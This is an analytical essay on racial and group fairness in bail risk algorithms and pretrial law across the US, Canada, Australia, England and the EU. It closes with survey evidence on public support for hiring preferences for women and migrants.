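The best-known estimates, now several years old, come from Corbett-Davies and colleagues. They built their own risk model for 3,377 defendants in Broward County and assumed that the court would detain 30 percent of them. If the court used the same risk cut-off for everyone, it would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Among those with no violent arrest in the next two years, the figures would be 32 percent and 14 percent.

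They then required the program to satisfy one of three fairness measures. One was equal detention rates across groups. The safest way to achieve this is to detain the riskiest 30 percent of each group, which requires a separate risk cut-off for each.

| What must be equal across races | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
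| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among people with no later violent arrest | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

These costs arise because the share of defendants jailed stays at 30 percent, so the program has to jail lower-risk White defendants to make up for the higher-risk Black defendants it frees. The court in the invented example jails no one extra, so it avoids that injustice, but it also prevents no additional crime to offset the releases.

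Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reached a more hopeful conclusion by comparing a program with human judges. They trained the program on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013, without data on race, to predict who would miss court. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the team started with people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were on record. They then used the program to select which of these people to jail, until it had jailed as many as stricter judges did.

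In a simulation for the whole city, the program would have cut missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed 42 percent fewer people with no more missed dates. Requiring equal release rates for all races would still have cut missed dates by about 23 percent. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department summary of the study, judges released about half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, who missed court at 3.6 times the average rate.

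The two studies are compatible. A program with a separate cut-off does worse than the best possible program, but it could still do better than judges do now, provided judges follow it. Megan Stevenson (2018) found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, release rates rose only slightly and judges soon returned to their old habits. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations against money bail more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar scores. Such overrides could also undo the effect of a more generous cut-off for Black defendants.

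Yang and Dobbie tried to remove the influence of race without a separate cut-off. A model that leaves out race gives extra weight to facts that are correlated with it. In their New York model, for example, a drunk-driving charge lowered the predicted risk of missing court by 7.2 percentage points when race was left out, but by 6.4 points when it was included. The charge was more common among White men, so in the race-blind model it was partly a proxy for being White.

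Yang and Dobbie's first remedy is to include race when estimating the weights, then ignore each defendant's race when calculating the score. The second is to estimate the weights from White defendants only and apply them to everyone. If the city released half of all defendants, Black men would make up 69.5 percent of those released under an ordinary race-blind model, 70.4 percent under the first remedy and 70.3 percent under the second. They estimate that, over five years, about 3,500 more Black defendants would be released under the first remedy than under the ordinary model, and about 3,100 more under the second. With 70 percent of defendants released, the second remedy did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

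These changes are small, and Black men made up 76 percent of the cases. The remedies correct the weights but don't change the records. If a man has three convictions for conduct police would have ignored elsewhere, all three still count under both remedies.

Changing who is eligible for detention might reduce racial disparities more. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study Finds Algorithms Used Appropriately Can Reduce Racial Disparities* describes simulations for New York City. In one, detention would fall overall, but courts would detain 22 percent of Black and 10 percent of White defendants. In another, judges would consider jail only for people charged with violence or domestic violence, and would use risk scores only to decide which of them to detain. Courts would detain 13 percent of each group and half as many people overall. This rule does not use race, but it would free some high-risk people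 charged with other offences.

### The constitutional obstacle

The Equal Protection Clause also binds courts. Judges apply "strict scrutiny" to racial classifications, whether they hurt or help a minority. Under this test, the government must have a compelling reason to use race and must use it no more than necessary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific cut-offs to trigger strict scrutiny, because a court might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky White one.

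When Yang and Dobbie wrote in 2020, no precedent applied these principles to predictive algorithms. The closest statement was in *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a Texas death penalty case in which the defence's own expert had testified that Black men were more likely to be violent. The Supreme Court said it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant's race made him dangerous. Some scholars still thought courts could allow race as one factor among many, as they then did in university admissions. The 2023 *Harvard* ruling removed most of the support for that view.

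The remaining exception is for remedying specific discrimination. A city such as New York, where a federal judge ruled in 2013 that police had stopped people unconstitutionally because of their race, would have the best case for using it. But a separate cut-off would also help Black defendants whom police had never wrongly stopped. The city could instead disregard convictions that began with an unlawful stop, whatever the defendant's race. Because that remedy is more precise and does not classify anyone by race, a court would probably reject the separate cut-off as unnecessary.

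The shared cut-off is much safer legally, even when its results are unequal. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a neutral rule violates the Equal Protection Clause only if officials adopted it for a discriminatory purpose. Title VII bans unjustified disparate impact by employers, but it does not cover bail decisions. A Black defendant in Broward County could not win an equal-protection case just by showing that one cut-off detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants.

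The remedies that Yang and Dobbie propose have a better chance in court because they always give the same score to defendants who differ only in race. Pauline Kim's argument about hiring software in *Race-Aware Algorithms* also supports them, though the stage at which race is used will not matter to a judge who thinks any use of race to change results is discrimination.

Courts treat the use of sex less strictly than the use of race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him to prison had seen a COMPAS risk score that took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his objection. It said that including sex made the score more accurate, because men and women reoffend at different rates, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court allowed judges to use such scores if they come with written warnings, including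 one about concerns that the scores are biased against minorities.

*Loomis* gives only limited support to using sex in bail decisions. It binds only Wisconsin courts and concerned sentencing, and the court decided it on due-process grounds because Loomis had not brought an equal-protection claim. Yang and Dobbie report that scholars disagree about whether such a claim would succeed. John Monahan thinks that public safety justifies using sex, while Sonja Starr argues that the Constitution forbids judging individuals by the averages for their sex. The reasoning in *Loomis* could support a race-specific cut-off only if the cut-off's designers showed that it made predictions of actual crime more accurate.

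### What US residents want from a bail algorithm

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 people in a sample designed to resemble the US population. Just over half judged bail decisions, and the rest judged bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of profiles of human or algorithmic decision-makers, whose results varied at random. For bail, each profile showed the crime rate among defendants released by mistake and the percentages of White and minority defendants wrongly held in jail.

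| One-point increase in | Change in the chance of being chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Crime rate | −1.1 points |
| Minority defendants wrongly held | −0.8 points |
| White defendants wrongly held | −0.6 points |
| Gap between those two rates | −0.2 points |

Respondents cared only a little about the gap between the groups. They valued closing a 20-point gap about as highly as cutting both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points. Yet when Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities, 26 percent put fairness first, compared with 20 percent who chose avoiding wrongful detention. People may be more willing to endorse fairness than to give up other goals for it. The survey format may also have made the gap less noticeable, since respondents had to work it out themselves, although those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

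Democrats and Republicans ranked their priorities in much the same order, whether a human or an algorithm made the decision. But Democrats and non-White respondents gave more weight to the wrongful detention of minority defendants than of White defendants, while Republicans weighted them equally. Respondents chose a human over an algorithm by 7.6 points overall, 4.5 points among Democrats and 12.7 among Republicans. They were equally likely to choose either when the crime rate under the algorithm was 8 points lower.

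A survey of 1,975 US residents by Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, found a larger difference between parties than Bansak and Paulson did. Democrats preferred a program with more equal effects, and Republicans preferred a more accurate one. The survey covered lending, insurance and healthcare instead of bail, but that alone is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Bansak and Paulson found similar priorities for loans and bail. A more likely reason is that Mourali and colleagues labelled the choices "equal treatment" and "equal impact", and so asked people to choose between two principles.

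Bansak and Paulson told respondents about results without mentioning separate cut-offs. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) instead asked about methods, having 329 US residents rate how fair it was, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts. Respondents rated the current charge and the adult criminal record as fair to use, juvenile records as less fair, and age, sex and race as unfair. For a young, very liberal respondent, the fitted ratings ranged from 1.1 for race to 5.7 for the description of the charge.

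Each step towards the conservative end of a five-point political scale raised the average fairness rating by 0.24 points, but people of all political views ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points less fair than others did. The sample was 74 percent White and 6 percent Black, and the roughly 19 Black respondents were too few to give a reliable estimate of Black Americans' views.

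The ranking is awkward for supporters of a separate cut-off, which would require using race, the factor respondents considered least fair. They considered the charge and the criminal record fairest, but unequal policing affects the score through both. However, the survey did not ask about using race in Black defendants' favour, and respondents may have imagined it counting against them. Lima and colleagues did ask about favouring marginalised defendants, and found more sympathy for this among non-White participants than among White ones.

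### Bail reform and risk tools since 2020

Reformers once promoted risk scores as the replacement for money bail. California's voters rejected that change in a 2020 referendum, after a campaign of roughly $10 million. Bansak and Paulson recount that the campaign portrayed the scores as discriminatory. Also in 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had long recommended risk tools, withdrew its support because of the tools' effect on racial disparities.

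Other states have relied more on the charge. In 2020 New York ended money bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, but later gave judges back some discretion. Its law requires any risk tool to be public, validated and free of racial bias. In 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail. Its judges may consult a risk score but may not detain anyone on the score alone.

Policy then shifted against pretrial release. In August 2025, President Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely ended money bail, so that federal agencies could cut funding to them. North Carolina restricted release without money bail that October, and in November Texas voters approved an amendment requiring judges to deny bail in some serious violent cases. The Public Safety Assessment and similar tools remained in use, and no American court is known to use different score cut-offs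 for different races.

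## Bail in Canada, Australia and England: taking account of a defendant's group

An American court that gave Black defendants a separate cut-off would probably violate the Constitution. In Canada, judges deciding on bail must give "particular attention" to the circumstances of Indigenous defendants, and the Australian state of Victoria has a similar rule for Aboriginal people. Neither rule sets a numerical weight for those circumstances, and there is no good evidence that either has reduced the share of Indigenous people among those jailed before trial. In 2025, England nearly adopted a milder rule about reports for sentencing judges, but Parliament banned it.

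### Canada: a sentencing rule moves to bail

The Canadian rule began with sentencing. In 1996 Parliament required courts to consider every reasonable alternative to prison for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of aboriginal offenders". The Department of Justice Canada's *Spotlight on Gladue* describes this requirement as partly a response to the high incarceration rate.

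The Supreme Court first interpreted those words in *R v Gladue* (1999). Jamie Gladue had been sentenced to three years for the manslaughter of her partner, and the Court left that sentence in place. But it held that judges sentencing an Indigenous person must consider the background that may have helped bring the person before the court, and the kinds of sentence that suit the person's heritage. In a passage that LawNow quotes, it accepted that an Indigenous offender's jail term "may in some circumstances be less" than another person's for the same offence.

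In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada denied that the rule was a "race-based discount". LawNow reports that the court also conceded that the rule had made no discernible difference to the overrepresentation of Indigenous people, and partly blamed courts that had misapplied it.

Section 493.2 of the *Criminal Code* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) has applied the same idea to bail since December 2019. It covers "Aboriginal accused" and anyone from a vulnerable population that is overrepresented in the criminal justice system and disadvantaged in getting bail. Parliament did not list those populations. During the debate, a speaker quoted on openparliament.ca warned that a closed list could leave some out, such as racial minorities.

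The ordinary bail criteria help to explain why people wanted such a rule. Judges ask whether a defendant has a job, a fixed address, family nearby and links to the community. The Department of Justice Canada's *Six Degrees from Liberation* points out that Aboriginal women often move to a city to escape a violent partner, and then appear in court with no address or community ties. Although the criteria are neutral, they put these women at a disadvantage for having fled violence.

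### How a judge applies section 493.2

A Canadian judge can refuse bail on three grounds: to make sure the defendant comes to court, to protect the public, or to maintain public confidence in the justice system. The prosecutor normally has to justify detention, but in a "reverse onus" case the defendant has to justify release.

The Supreme Court of Yukon's *R v James* (2025) sets out how section 493.2 fits into the bail decision. Kashies James, a citizen of the Carcross/Tagish First Nation, was awaiting trial for sexual assault. Police alleged that he had twice broken his bail conditions, so he had to show why he should be released. In May 2025 the prosecution and defence jointly proposed releasing him to supervised housing. The bail judge refused and did not mention that James was Indigenous. In June, Chief Justice Duncan ruled that this omission was an error of law and made a new bail decision.

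The judge must first establish whether the defendant belongs to one of the groups in section 493.2, and since January 2024 must state on the record how they determined this. The judge must then learn about the defendant's circumstances. Lawyers should supply the details, but if they don't, the judge can still consider widely known facts, such as the lasting harm done by residential schools, which separated Indigenous children from their families. James's mother and grandmother had both attended residential schools. He had lost his mother at ten and could not read or write.

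The judge then rereads the criminal record with this in mind. James had nine convictions for disobeying court orders, but nobody could tell Duncan what had happened in each case, and a breach can be anything from a missed appointment to a serious crime. One of James's two recent alleged breaches was for being out 27 minutes after curfew, and the other came after his father's body was found under a bridge.

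The judge next considers the release plan. If family breakdown has left a defendant without a surety, a person who promises to supervise them, the court can look for a substitute. For James, the substitute was a programme on the Whitehorse jail's property with staff on duty day and night. Last, the judge returns to the three grounds for detention. If a substantial likelihood of further crime remains, the defendant stays in jail, whatever the reasons behind it. Duncan concluded that the programme's housing reduced the danger enough and released James.

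Judges disagree about how much section 493.2 adds. The Ontario Bar Association's *Section 493.2 of the Criminal Code* quotes rulings that it exists to "release more of the accused described in the provision". But the court in one of those rulings, *R v E.B.* (2020), also repeated an older warning that a dangerous person is "no less dangerous" for belonging to a vulnerable group, quoted in Law360 Canada's *Gladue principles, other considerations must be realized at bail*. In the Court of Quebec's *R. c. Kadjulik* (2021), the judge complained that Parliament had not specified how an accused's circumstances should affect the result, and held that they could not override public safety.

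In two Newfoundland cases that Duncan discusses, a judge had little or no information about how being Indigenous had affected the defendant, and gave it no significant weight. Duncan noted that the judge had not considered the general history either. Under the judge's approach, the section does nothing for a defendant whose lawyer is unprepared, whereas under Duncan's it always has some effect. If the court knows nothing else about the defendant, that effect can rest only on the defendant's group.

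### Zora and the law of 2026

The Supreme Court of Canada's ruling in *R. v. Zora* (2020) applies to all defendants, but it may be the most useful Canadian ruling for Indigenous defendants. Chaycen Zora's bail conditions required him to come to the door within five minutes when an officer checked on him. He missed two checks, and said he had gone to bed early because of his methadone treatment and had not heard the door. The Court unanimously ordered a new trial because breaching bail is a crime only if the person knows they are breaching a condition or knowingly runs a serious risk of breaching it.

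The Court also told judges to impose as few conditions as possible, and none that the defendant cannot meet. An alcoholic, for example, is likely to break a ban on drinking. Each breach can lead to up to two years in prison and makes bail harder to get next time. York University's *R v Zora* (2020), a commentary on the ruling, reports that the Court saw Indigenous people, the poor and people with addictions or mental illness as the most affected by bail conditions. Imposing fewer conditions on everyone should therefore help these groups most, without judges having to consider a defendant's group.

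The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-14* (2026) has since tightened the bail rules around section 493.2, without amending the section itself. Judges used to give "primary consideration" to releasing any defendant at the earliest reasonable opportunity. They may no longer do so in reverse onus cases, where the defendant must now "clearly" demonstrate that the release plan deals with the risks. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bail and Sentencing Reform Act* (2026) lists new reverse onus offences, including breaking into a home and extortion with violence. The changes took effect on 15 July 2026 and, according to the department's text of the Act, also govern bail in cases already under way.

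A defendant like James would face the stricter test today, because alleged breaches of bail reverse the onus. He might still pass the test, since his release rested on a detailed plan. Defendants without a place in supervised housing are at greater risk of detention. The Act also bars people with a serious conviction in the past ten years from acting as sureties. In *Submission to Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs*, Rahim and Sapers (2026) objected on behalf of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association that this would affect Indigenous and Black families most, since more of their members have criminal records. The final version of the Act allows an exception if no other suitable surety is available and the appointment is in the interests of justice.

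### Whether the Canadian rule changed anything

Rogin's *Gladue and Bail* (2017) put Aboriginal people at about 3 percent of Canada's population and 21 percent of those on remand. In Statistics Canada's figures for all admissions to provincial and territorial jails, which include remand, Indigenous adults made up about 31 percent in 2018–19, just before section 493.2 took effect, and about a third in the early 2020s. The two sources count different things, but neither shows any sign of a fall. Rahim and Sapers report that people awaiting trial rose from 20 percent of inmates in provincial and territorial jails in 1984 to 76 percent in 2024.

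The section may still have helped some defendants, since the share might have risen further without it. Testing this would require comparing similar defendants before and after 2019, allowing for the pandemic, but Canada lacks the data. Rahim and Sapers quote three successive justice ministers admitting this. The 2026 Act requires an annual report on bail, including differences between groups.

Another possibility is that judges often ignore the section. Rahim and Sapers found only three cases that cited the duty to record how the judge had considered the section, although that duty applies to every bail order. Most bail rulings are oral and unpublished, so the search undercounts compliance, but even a careful decision can leave the matter out, as the first judge's did in James's case.

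### Ewert: a score must be valid for the people it rates

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to measure psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' designers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased and had kept using them without checking. Two judges dissented on this point. They read the statute as requiring the service to keep correct records of facts such as an inmate's age and test scores, but not to research the tests themselves.

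Ewert lost his constitutional claims because he had shown only that nobody knew whether the tools exaggerated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, not that they did. The ruling therefore requires evidence that the tools are accurate, but not lower scores for Indigenous prisoners. If a study found that a tool predicted rearrest equally well for Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners, the service could keep using it, even if heavier policing had inflated the number of Indigenous people rearrested.

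The case concerned prisons, and the duty comes from a statute that does not govern bail courts. The court's reasoning would still make it hard for any court to defend adopting an untested score. The majority wrote that the prison system must stop assuming that treating all offenders the same way is fair. To follow that advice, a Canadian designer might have to consider giving each group its own formula. American designers, who leave race out of the score, can hardly go that far.

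### Victoria and the death of Veronica Nelson

Section 3A of Victoria's Bail Act, in force since 2011, originally required anyone deciding on an Aboriginal person's bail to consider issues arising from the person's Aboriginality, including cultural background and ties to extended family or place. For instance, the need to attend a funeral far away might explain a missed court date or justify a more flexible curfew.

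Other changes soon outweighed it. In January 2017 a man on bail drove into pedestrians in central Melbourne, killing six people. Victoria's parliament responded with a much wider reverse onus. A person charged with repeated minor offences while on bail could now have to show "exceptional circumstances", the same test as for someone accused of murder.

Veronica Nelson, a 37-year-old Aboriginal woman, faced that test after police arrested her in December 2019 over shoplifting and missed court dates. She represented herself at a short hearing, and the magistrate refused bail, although section 3A applied to her. She died in a prison cell on 2 January 2020, after calling for help on the intercom through the night. In January 2023 the coroner, Simon McGregor, found that proper medical care could have saved her and that the bail law discriminated against Aboriginal people in its effects. He called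 for the urgent repeal of much of the reverse onus.

Victoria's parliament rewrote section 3A with effect from March 2024. Decision-makers must now consider the systemic discrimination that has put so many Aboriginal people in jail, the greater danger they face in custody and the protective value of family and culture. They must also consider personal matters such as trauma, homelessness and time in state care. Anyone who refuses bail must identify what they considered. The same reform removed the reverse onus for repeated minor offending, which probably matters more because it changes the test itself for all defendants. In 2025, amid alarm about youth crime, Victoria tightened bail twice but left section 3A in place.

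According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people were about 37 percent of the country's prisoners in mid-2025, and a similar share of its unsentenced prisoners, though they are less than 4 percent of the population. In Victoria, the number of Aboriginal people on remand rose several-fold in the decade after section 3A took effect. The stricter bail tests of 2018 contributed to that rise, so it does not prove that the section had no effect, but any effect was too small to offset those tests.

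Australian judges are warier than Canadian judges of taking a defendant's group into account. In *Bugmy v The Queen* (2013), a sentencing case, the High Court held that a childhood of violence and deprivation can make an offender less blameworthy, and that this effect does not fade with time. But unlike the Canadian court in *Gladue* and *Ipeelee*, it declined to give weight to the high rate of Aboriginal imprisonment, because sentencing would then no longer be justice for the individual. Victoria's new section 3A adopts the Canadian approach for bail.

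### England: a dispute about who gets a report

The English dispute was about sentencing, which comes after conviction. Probation officers write pre-sentence reports, which describe an offender's circumstances and suggest a suitable sentence. A court should normally get one before sending someone to prison, but may decide it is unnecessary.

On 5 March 2025 the Sentencing Council, the independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a guideline listing offenders for whom a pre-sentence report would "normally be considered necessary". The list included women, young adults, carers, people facing a first prison sentence, and anyone from an ethnic, cultural or faith minority. Robert Jenrick, the opposition's justice spokesman, called this "two-tier" justice. Shabana Mahmood, the Labour justice secretary, also objected, saying nobody should be treated differently because of race or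 religion, and asked the council to reconsider. It refused, saying that a report only gives the judge information and that ethnic minorities receive harsher sentences for some crimes.

After the government promised to legislate, the council suspended the guideline, hours before it was due to take effect on 1 April. The Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025 became law in June. Guidelines on these reports may no longer include provisions "framed by reference to different personal characteristics", such as race, religion or cultural background, but judges can still order a report on anyone.

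A similar row broke out over bail. Newspapers reported that the Ministry of Justice had told staff in its guidance to give priority to certain groups, including ethnic minorities, when preparing bail information, a short report for which staff check, for example, whether a defendant has somewhere to live. The government said it was reviewing the guidance. The court still applied the same test to everyone, so headlines about priority "for bail" were wrong, but a defendant with a verified address has a better chance of passing that test.

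The council's defence has the same weakness. It had reason to list the people who should get reports only if reports help, and in that case a place on the list was an advantage. Probation officers have limited time, so reports, unlike bail, are scarce, and giving one person priority can leave another without one. The council's better answer was that its list also covered a great many White men, including any who faced prison for the first time.

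### Individual assessment or affirmative action

All these rules take group membership into account to help disadvantaged groups, so they fit the broad definition of affirmative action, though courts prefer to call them individual assessment. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca told Canadian legislators that the sentencing rule "doesn't mandate a different result; it mandates a different approach".

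Most of Duncan's reasoning about James supports this. She considered his childhood, his drinking and his chances of treatment, and she could have done the same for a White man with the same history. But she rejected James's other complaints, and could reopen the case only because the first judge had erred by not mentioning that he was Indigenous. Unless he belonged to another vulnerable population, a White defendant with the same history and plan would not have had that ground of review, and might well have waited in jail for his trial in September.

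When Duncan considered public confidence, she also took into account the overrepresentation of Indigenous people in jail, which is a fact about the group rather than about James. It carried little weight on its own and could not have led her to release a man she thought dangerous. In effect, this factor can decide only close cases.

Critics who call this unequal justice make a fair point, since a White defendant may have had the same childhood. Under *Bugmy*, deprivation counts for every defendant, which meets this objection. But somebody has to prove the deprivation, and bail hearings are quick. Canada's rule requires the judge to ask about it. Requiring every court to ask every defendant the same questions would be even fairer, if courts had the time.

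The constitutional rules also differ from the American ones. Canada's Charter of Rights expressly permits programmes to improve the conditions of people disadvantaged by race, and the Supreme Court relied on that clause in *R v Kapp* (2008) to uphold fishing licences reserved for Indigenous communities. Victoria's human rights charter has a similar clause. A Canadian court would therefore not reject section 493.2 merely because it mentions a group, but a fixed reduction in risk scores would be much harder to defend as an assessment of the individual.

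### Whether a program could do it

Suppose a program gives two points for each violent conviction and one for each breach of a court order, and the court detains anyone who reaches six. An Indigenous defendant with six curfew breaches and another with three assault convictions would both score six.

| Rule (invented example) | Six missed curfews | Three assaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original score | 6, detained | 6, detained |
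| Two points off for every Indigenous defendant | 4, released | 4, released |
| Half a point for a breach that harmed nobody | 3, released | 6, detained |

The fixed bonus treats the two alike, which Canadian judges say the law does not do. The last rule is closer to *Zora*. It needs no data on ethnicity, and it would also release a White defendant with six missed curfews. Its designer would have to check that such breaches predict little violence, and clerks would have to record what each breach involved, which Duncan could not find out even for one man.

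A program could also help without changing any score, by reminding the judge to ask about a defendant's background, listing the facts still missing and searching for an available place in supervised housing. James was released because he had such a place, which a formula based on his record would not have found.

Training a program on past decisions under section 493.2 would be a mistake, because the program would learn the average effect of being Indigenous on judges' decisions and apply it to every Indigenous defendant. That would be a bonus if judges had been lenient, or a penalty if they had not. The general weight for overrepresentation is the easiest part of the law to automate, because it is the same for every Indigenous defendant, but it is also the part most open to criticism as unequal justice.

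### Continental Europe and the AI Act

Where courts demand money or a surety, poor defendants can stay in jail because they cannot pay or do not know anyone suitable to act as surety. German and French law also allow a deposit, but judges there seldom use it. These judges decide whether there is enough suspicion and a specific reason to detain the defendant, such as a risk of fleeing, tampering with evidence or, for certain crimes, reoffending. The European Court of Human Rights requires reasons for detention that relate to the particular defendant.

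The disadvantage therefore appears mainly when courts judge whether a defendant will flee. Foreigners, and Roma without a registered address, can seem to have nothing keeping them in the country. The EU's remedy applies regardless of ethnicity. Since 2009, its law has provided for defendants who live in another member state to await trial at home under supervision, though courts have made little use of this. Taking account of a defendant's group has also harmed minorities. In *Paraskeva Todorova v. Bulgaria* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Bulgaria because a judge had refused a Roma woman a suspended sentence partly by citing a sense of impunity among minorities.

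Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or on their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence and number of children among the facts that should not determine such a prediction.

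Systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement authorities are legal but "high-risk" if they do not rely solely on profiling. Systems that help judges to research and apply the law are also "high-risk". Suppliers of both kinds will have the same duties as suppliers of hiring software, from the same date in December 2027.

It is uncertain whether the bail program that Lima and colleagues described would be legal. The charges and criminal record it used are verifiable facts, but it used them to forecast a new offence, while the exception concerns a crime that has already happened. If a judge followed the program's score without looking further, this would be hard to distinguish from pure profiling. If the judge weighed the score alongside the evidence and the defendant's circumstances, the program would be more likely to count as high-risk and legal.

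The ban applies whichever group a program favours, so it also covers a program that lowers the scores of marginalised defendants. The new permission to use ethnic data to correct bias does not authorise a lower score for a whole group. It might allow a supplier to check whether the score works as well for Roma defendants as for others, which is the kind of check that Canada's prison service neglected.

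## What people in different countries think of preference in hiring

In most of the 60 countries that Gallup surveyed in 2020 and 2021, a majority said that women should get priority for leadership jobs. The exceptions included the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain and Germany. Support tends to be lower where women are closer to equality with men. In the European countries that researchers have compared, preferences that help immigrants have less support than those that help women. The questions also differ greatly from survey to survey, and India comes first in one international ranking and last in another.

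### Priority for women in 60 countries

The broadest evidence is in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* by Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023, revised January 2026). The economists added questions to the Gallup World Poll, which interviewed 66,214 people aged 15 and over in countries with 85 percent of the world's population. About half, 32,945, said whether they agreed that government and companies should "give priority to women when hiring for leadership positions". The others answered a question about women's freedom to work outside the home. A typical country therefore has about 500 answers on priority, which is enough to show a difference between India and Germany but not between Germany and the United States.

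On average, 66.6 percent agreed, with every country counted equally regardless of population. Support was highest in India (93.5 percent) and South Africa (93.1 percent), and lowest in the Czech Republic (28.4 percent) and South Korea (29.9 percent). The United States had the ninth-lowest support, with 45 percent of women and 38 percent of men in favour.

Women were more supportive than men in every country, with averages of 73.1 percent for women and 60.0 percent for men. The gap was widest in Israel, where 66 percent of women and 27 percent of men agreed, and in Algeria, where 48 percent of women and 14 percent of men did.

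Most men and most women agreed in 37 countries. In another eight, there was a majority only because of women's support. Supporters were a minority in the remaining 15. In 12 of those, neither most men nor most women agreed. In the other three, including Israel, most women agreed, but too few men did to produce a majority.

### Whether people answered honestly

People may tell an interviewer what they think sounds respectable. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this in several ways, one of which was an online experiment with 1,006 US participants. Half answered the question directly. The others first rolled a virtual die and kept the number to themselves. They had to say "no" if it showed 1 and "yes" if it showed 6, and otherwise they gave their real opinion. Nobody could tell what any one person's "yes" meant, but the researchers could still work out the level of support. If *s* is the true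 share of supporters, the share of people who say "yes" is

1/6 + (4/6) × *s*.

For example, if 38 percent say "yes", true support is 32 percent. The two methods gave estimates of 35 and 32 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = .589). An experiment of this size could miss a bias of a few points, but not one large enough to change the US result much.

In the Gallup survey, people gave much the same answers to male and female interviewers. People who reported more good deeds, such as giving to charity, were not consistently more likely to agree. The team also asked some respondents to guess how many people in their country would say they agreed, and others to guess how many would truly agree. The two groups' guesses were almost identical.

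These checks are weaker for the countries at the top of the ranking. The die experiment took place only in the United States, and the team did not have the interviewers' sex for India or South Africa. None of the checks deals directly with people who agree to whatever an interviewer reads out, but that habit is unlikely to explain the Indian figure. India ranked first in support for giving women priority but ninth from the bottom in support for women being free to work outside the home, which was just as easy to agree with.

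### Why support is lower where women are more equal

Bursztyn and colleagues divided the countries into thirds using a United Nations index that covers women's employment and political power, among other things. About 78 percent of respondents supported priority in the least equal third, 65 percent in the middle third and 46 percent in the most equal third. Algeria is among the least equal countries in the survey, yet its support was the third lowest.

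People may stop asking for a remedy once the problem looks smaller. Political scientists compare this to a thermostat, which turns the heating down when the room is warm. Some of the Gallup data fit this explanation. People who thought their country treated women with respect and dignity were 7 points less likely to support priority than others in the same country. In the most equal third of countries, where more people held that view, the difference was 11 points.

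Graduates were also 9 percentage points less likely to support giving women priority for leadership jobs than people in the same country with only basic schooling. The gap was 13 points in the most equal third of countries, which also has more graduates. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that education makes people value merit more. The effect was stronger among men, and highly educated men have the most to lose from such priority.

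Neither explanation accounts for much of the 32-point gap between the most and least equal thirds of countries. Even if the share of graduates were 50 points higher in the most equal third, the 9-point difference between graduates and others would lower average support there by less than 5 points. The same arithmetic applies to the belief that women are respected. Most of the gap probably comes from something that people in a country share, such as its politics, its labour market or the way they understand the question. "Priority" may sound like letting women in at all where hardly any women run companies, and like passing over a better man where many do. Gallup did not ask people which meaning they had in mind.

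Self-interest doesn't explain the differences between countries either, because women are about half the population nearly everywhere. It may well explain why women were more supportive than men, though.

The most equal countries are mostly rich, but evidence from within Europe counts against wealth as the main explanation for the pattern. In 2011 interviewers for the EU's Eurobarometer survey asked 19,412 people in the 27 countries that were then members about laws to balance the numbers of men and women on company boards. As described in the question, the laws would take qualifications into account and would not automatically benefit either sex, which is close to what the Court of Justice requires. Support was lower in countries where more women had jobs and political office, even after allowing for national income.

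Support for board quotas was linked most strongly to attitudes to government, and was higher in countries where more people wanted the state to reduce differences in income. It was not reliably higher where more people thought that equally competent women should hold an equal share of leadership positions, a result people can want while still objecting to the state imposing it.

Eurobarometer's question was not neutral, because it named several countries that had already acted, including France and Spain. The survey also predates most of Europe's quota laws. Differences between countries accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in answers, and the rest was between people in the same country.

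### Which group the preference helps

People in India and South Africa overwhelmingly supported giving priority to women. That support does not show how many people there support reserved posts for Dalits or targets for Black managers.

Möhring and Teney (2024), in *Public support for affirmative action policies favouring women and migrants in recruitment*, tested how much support for preference in hiring depends on the group it favours. They asked 4,264 members of an online panel in Denmark, France and Germany about an imaginary rule for filling a management job that favoured women or immigrants only over equally qualified candidates. In all three countries, people were significantly more supportive when the rule favoured women. Germans were more supportive than Danes of the rule for women, but the two groups were about equally unenthusiastic about the rule for immigrants.

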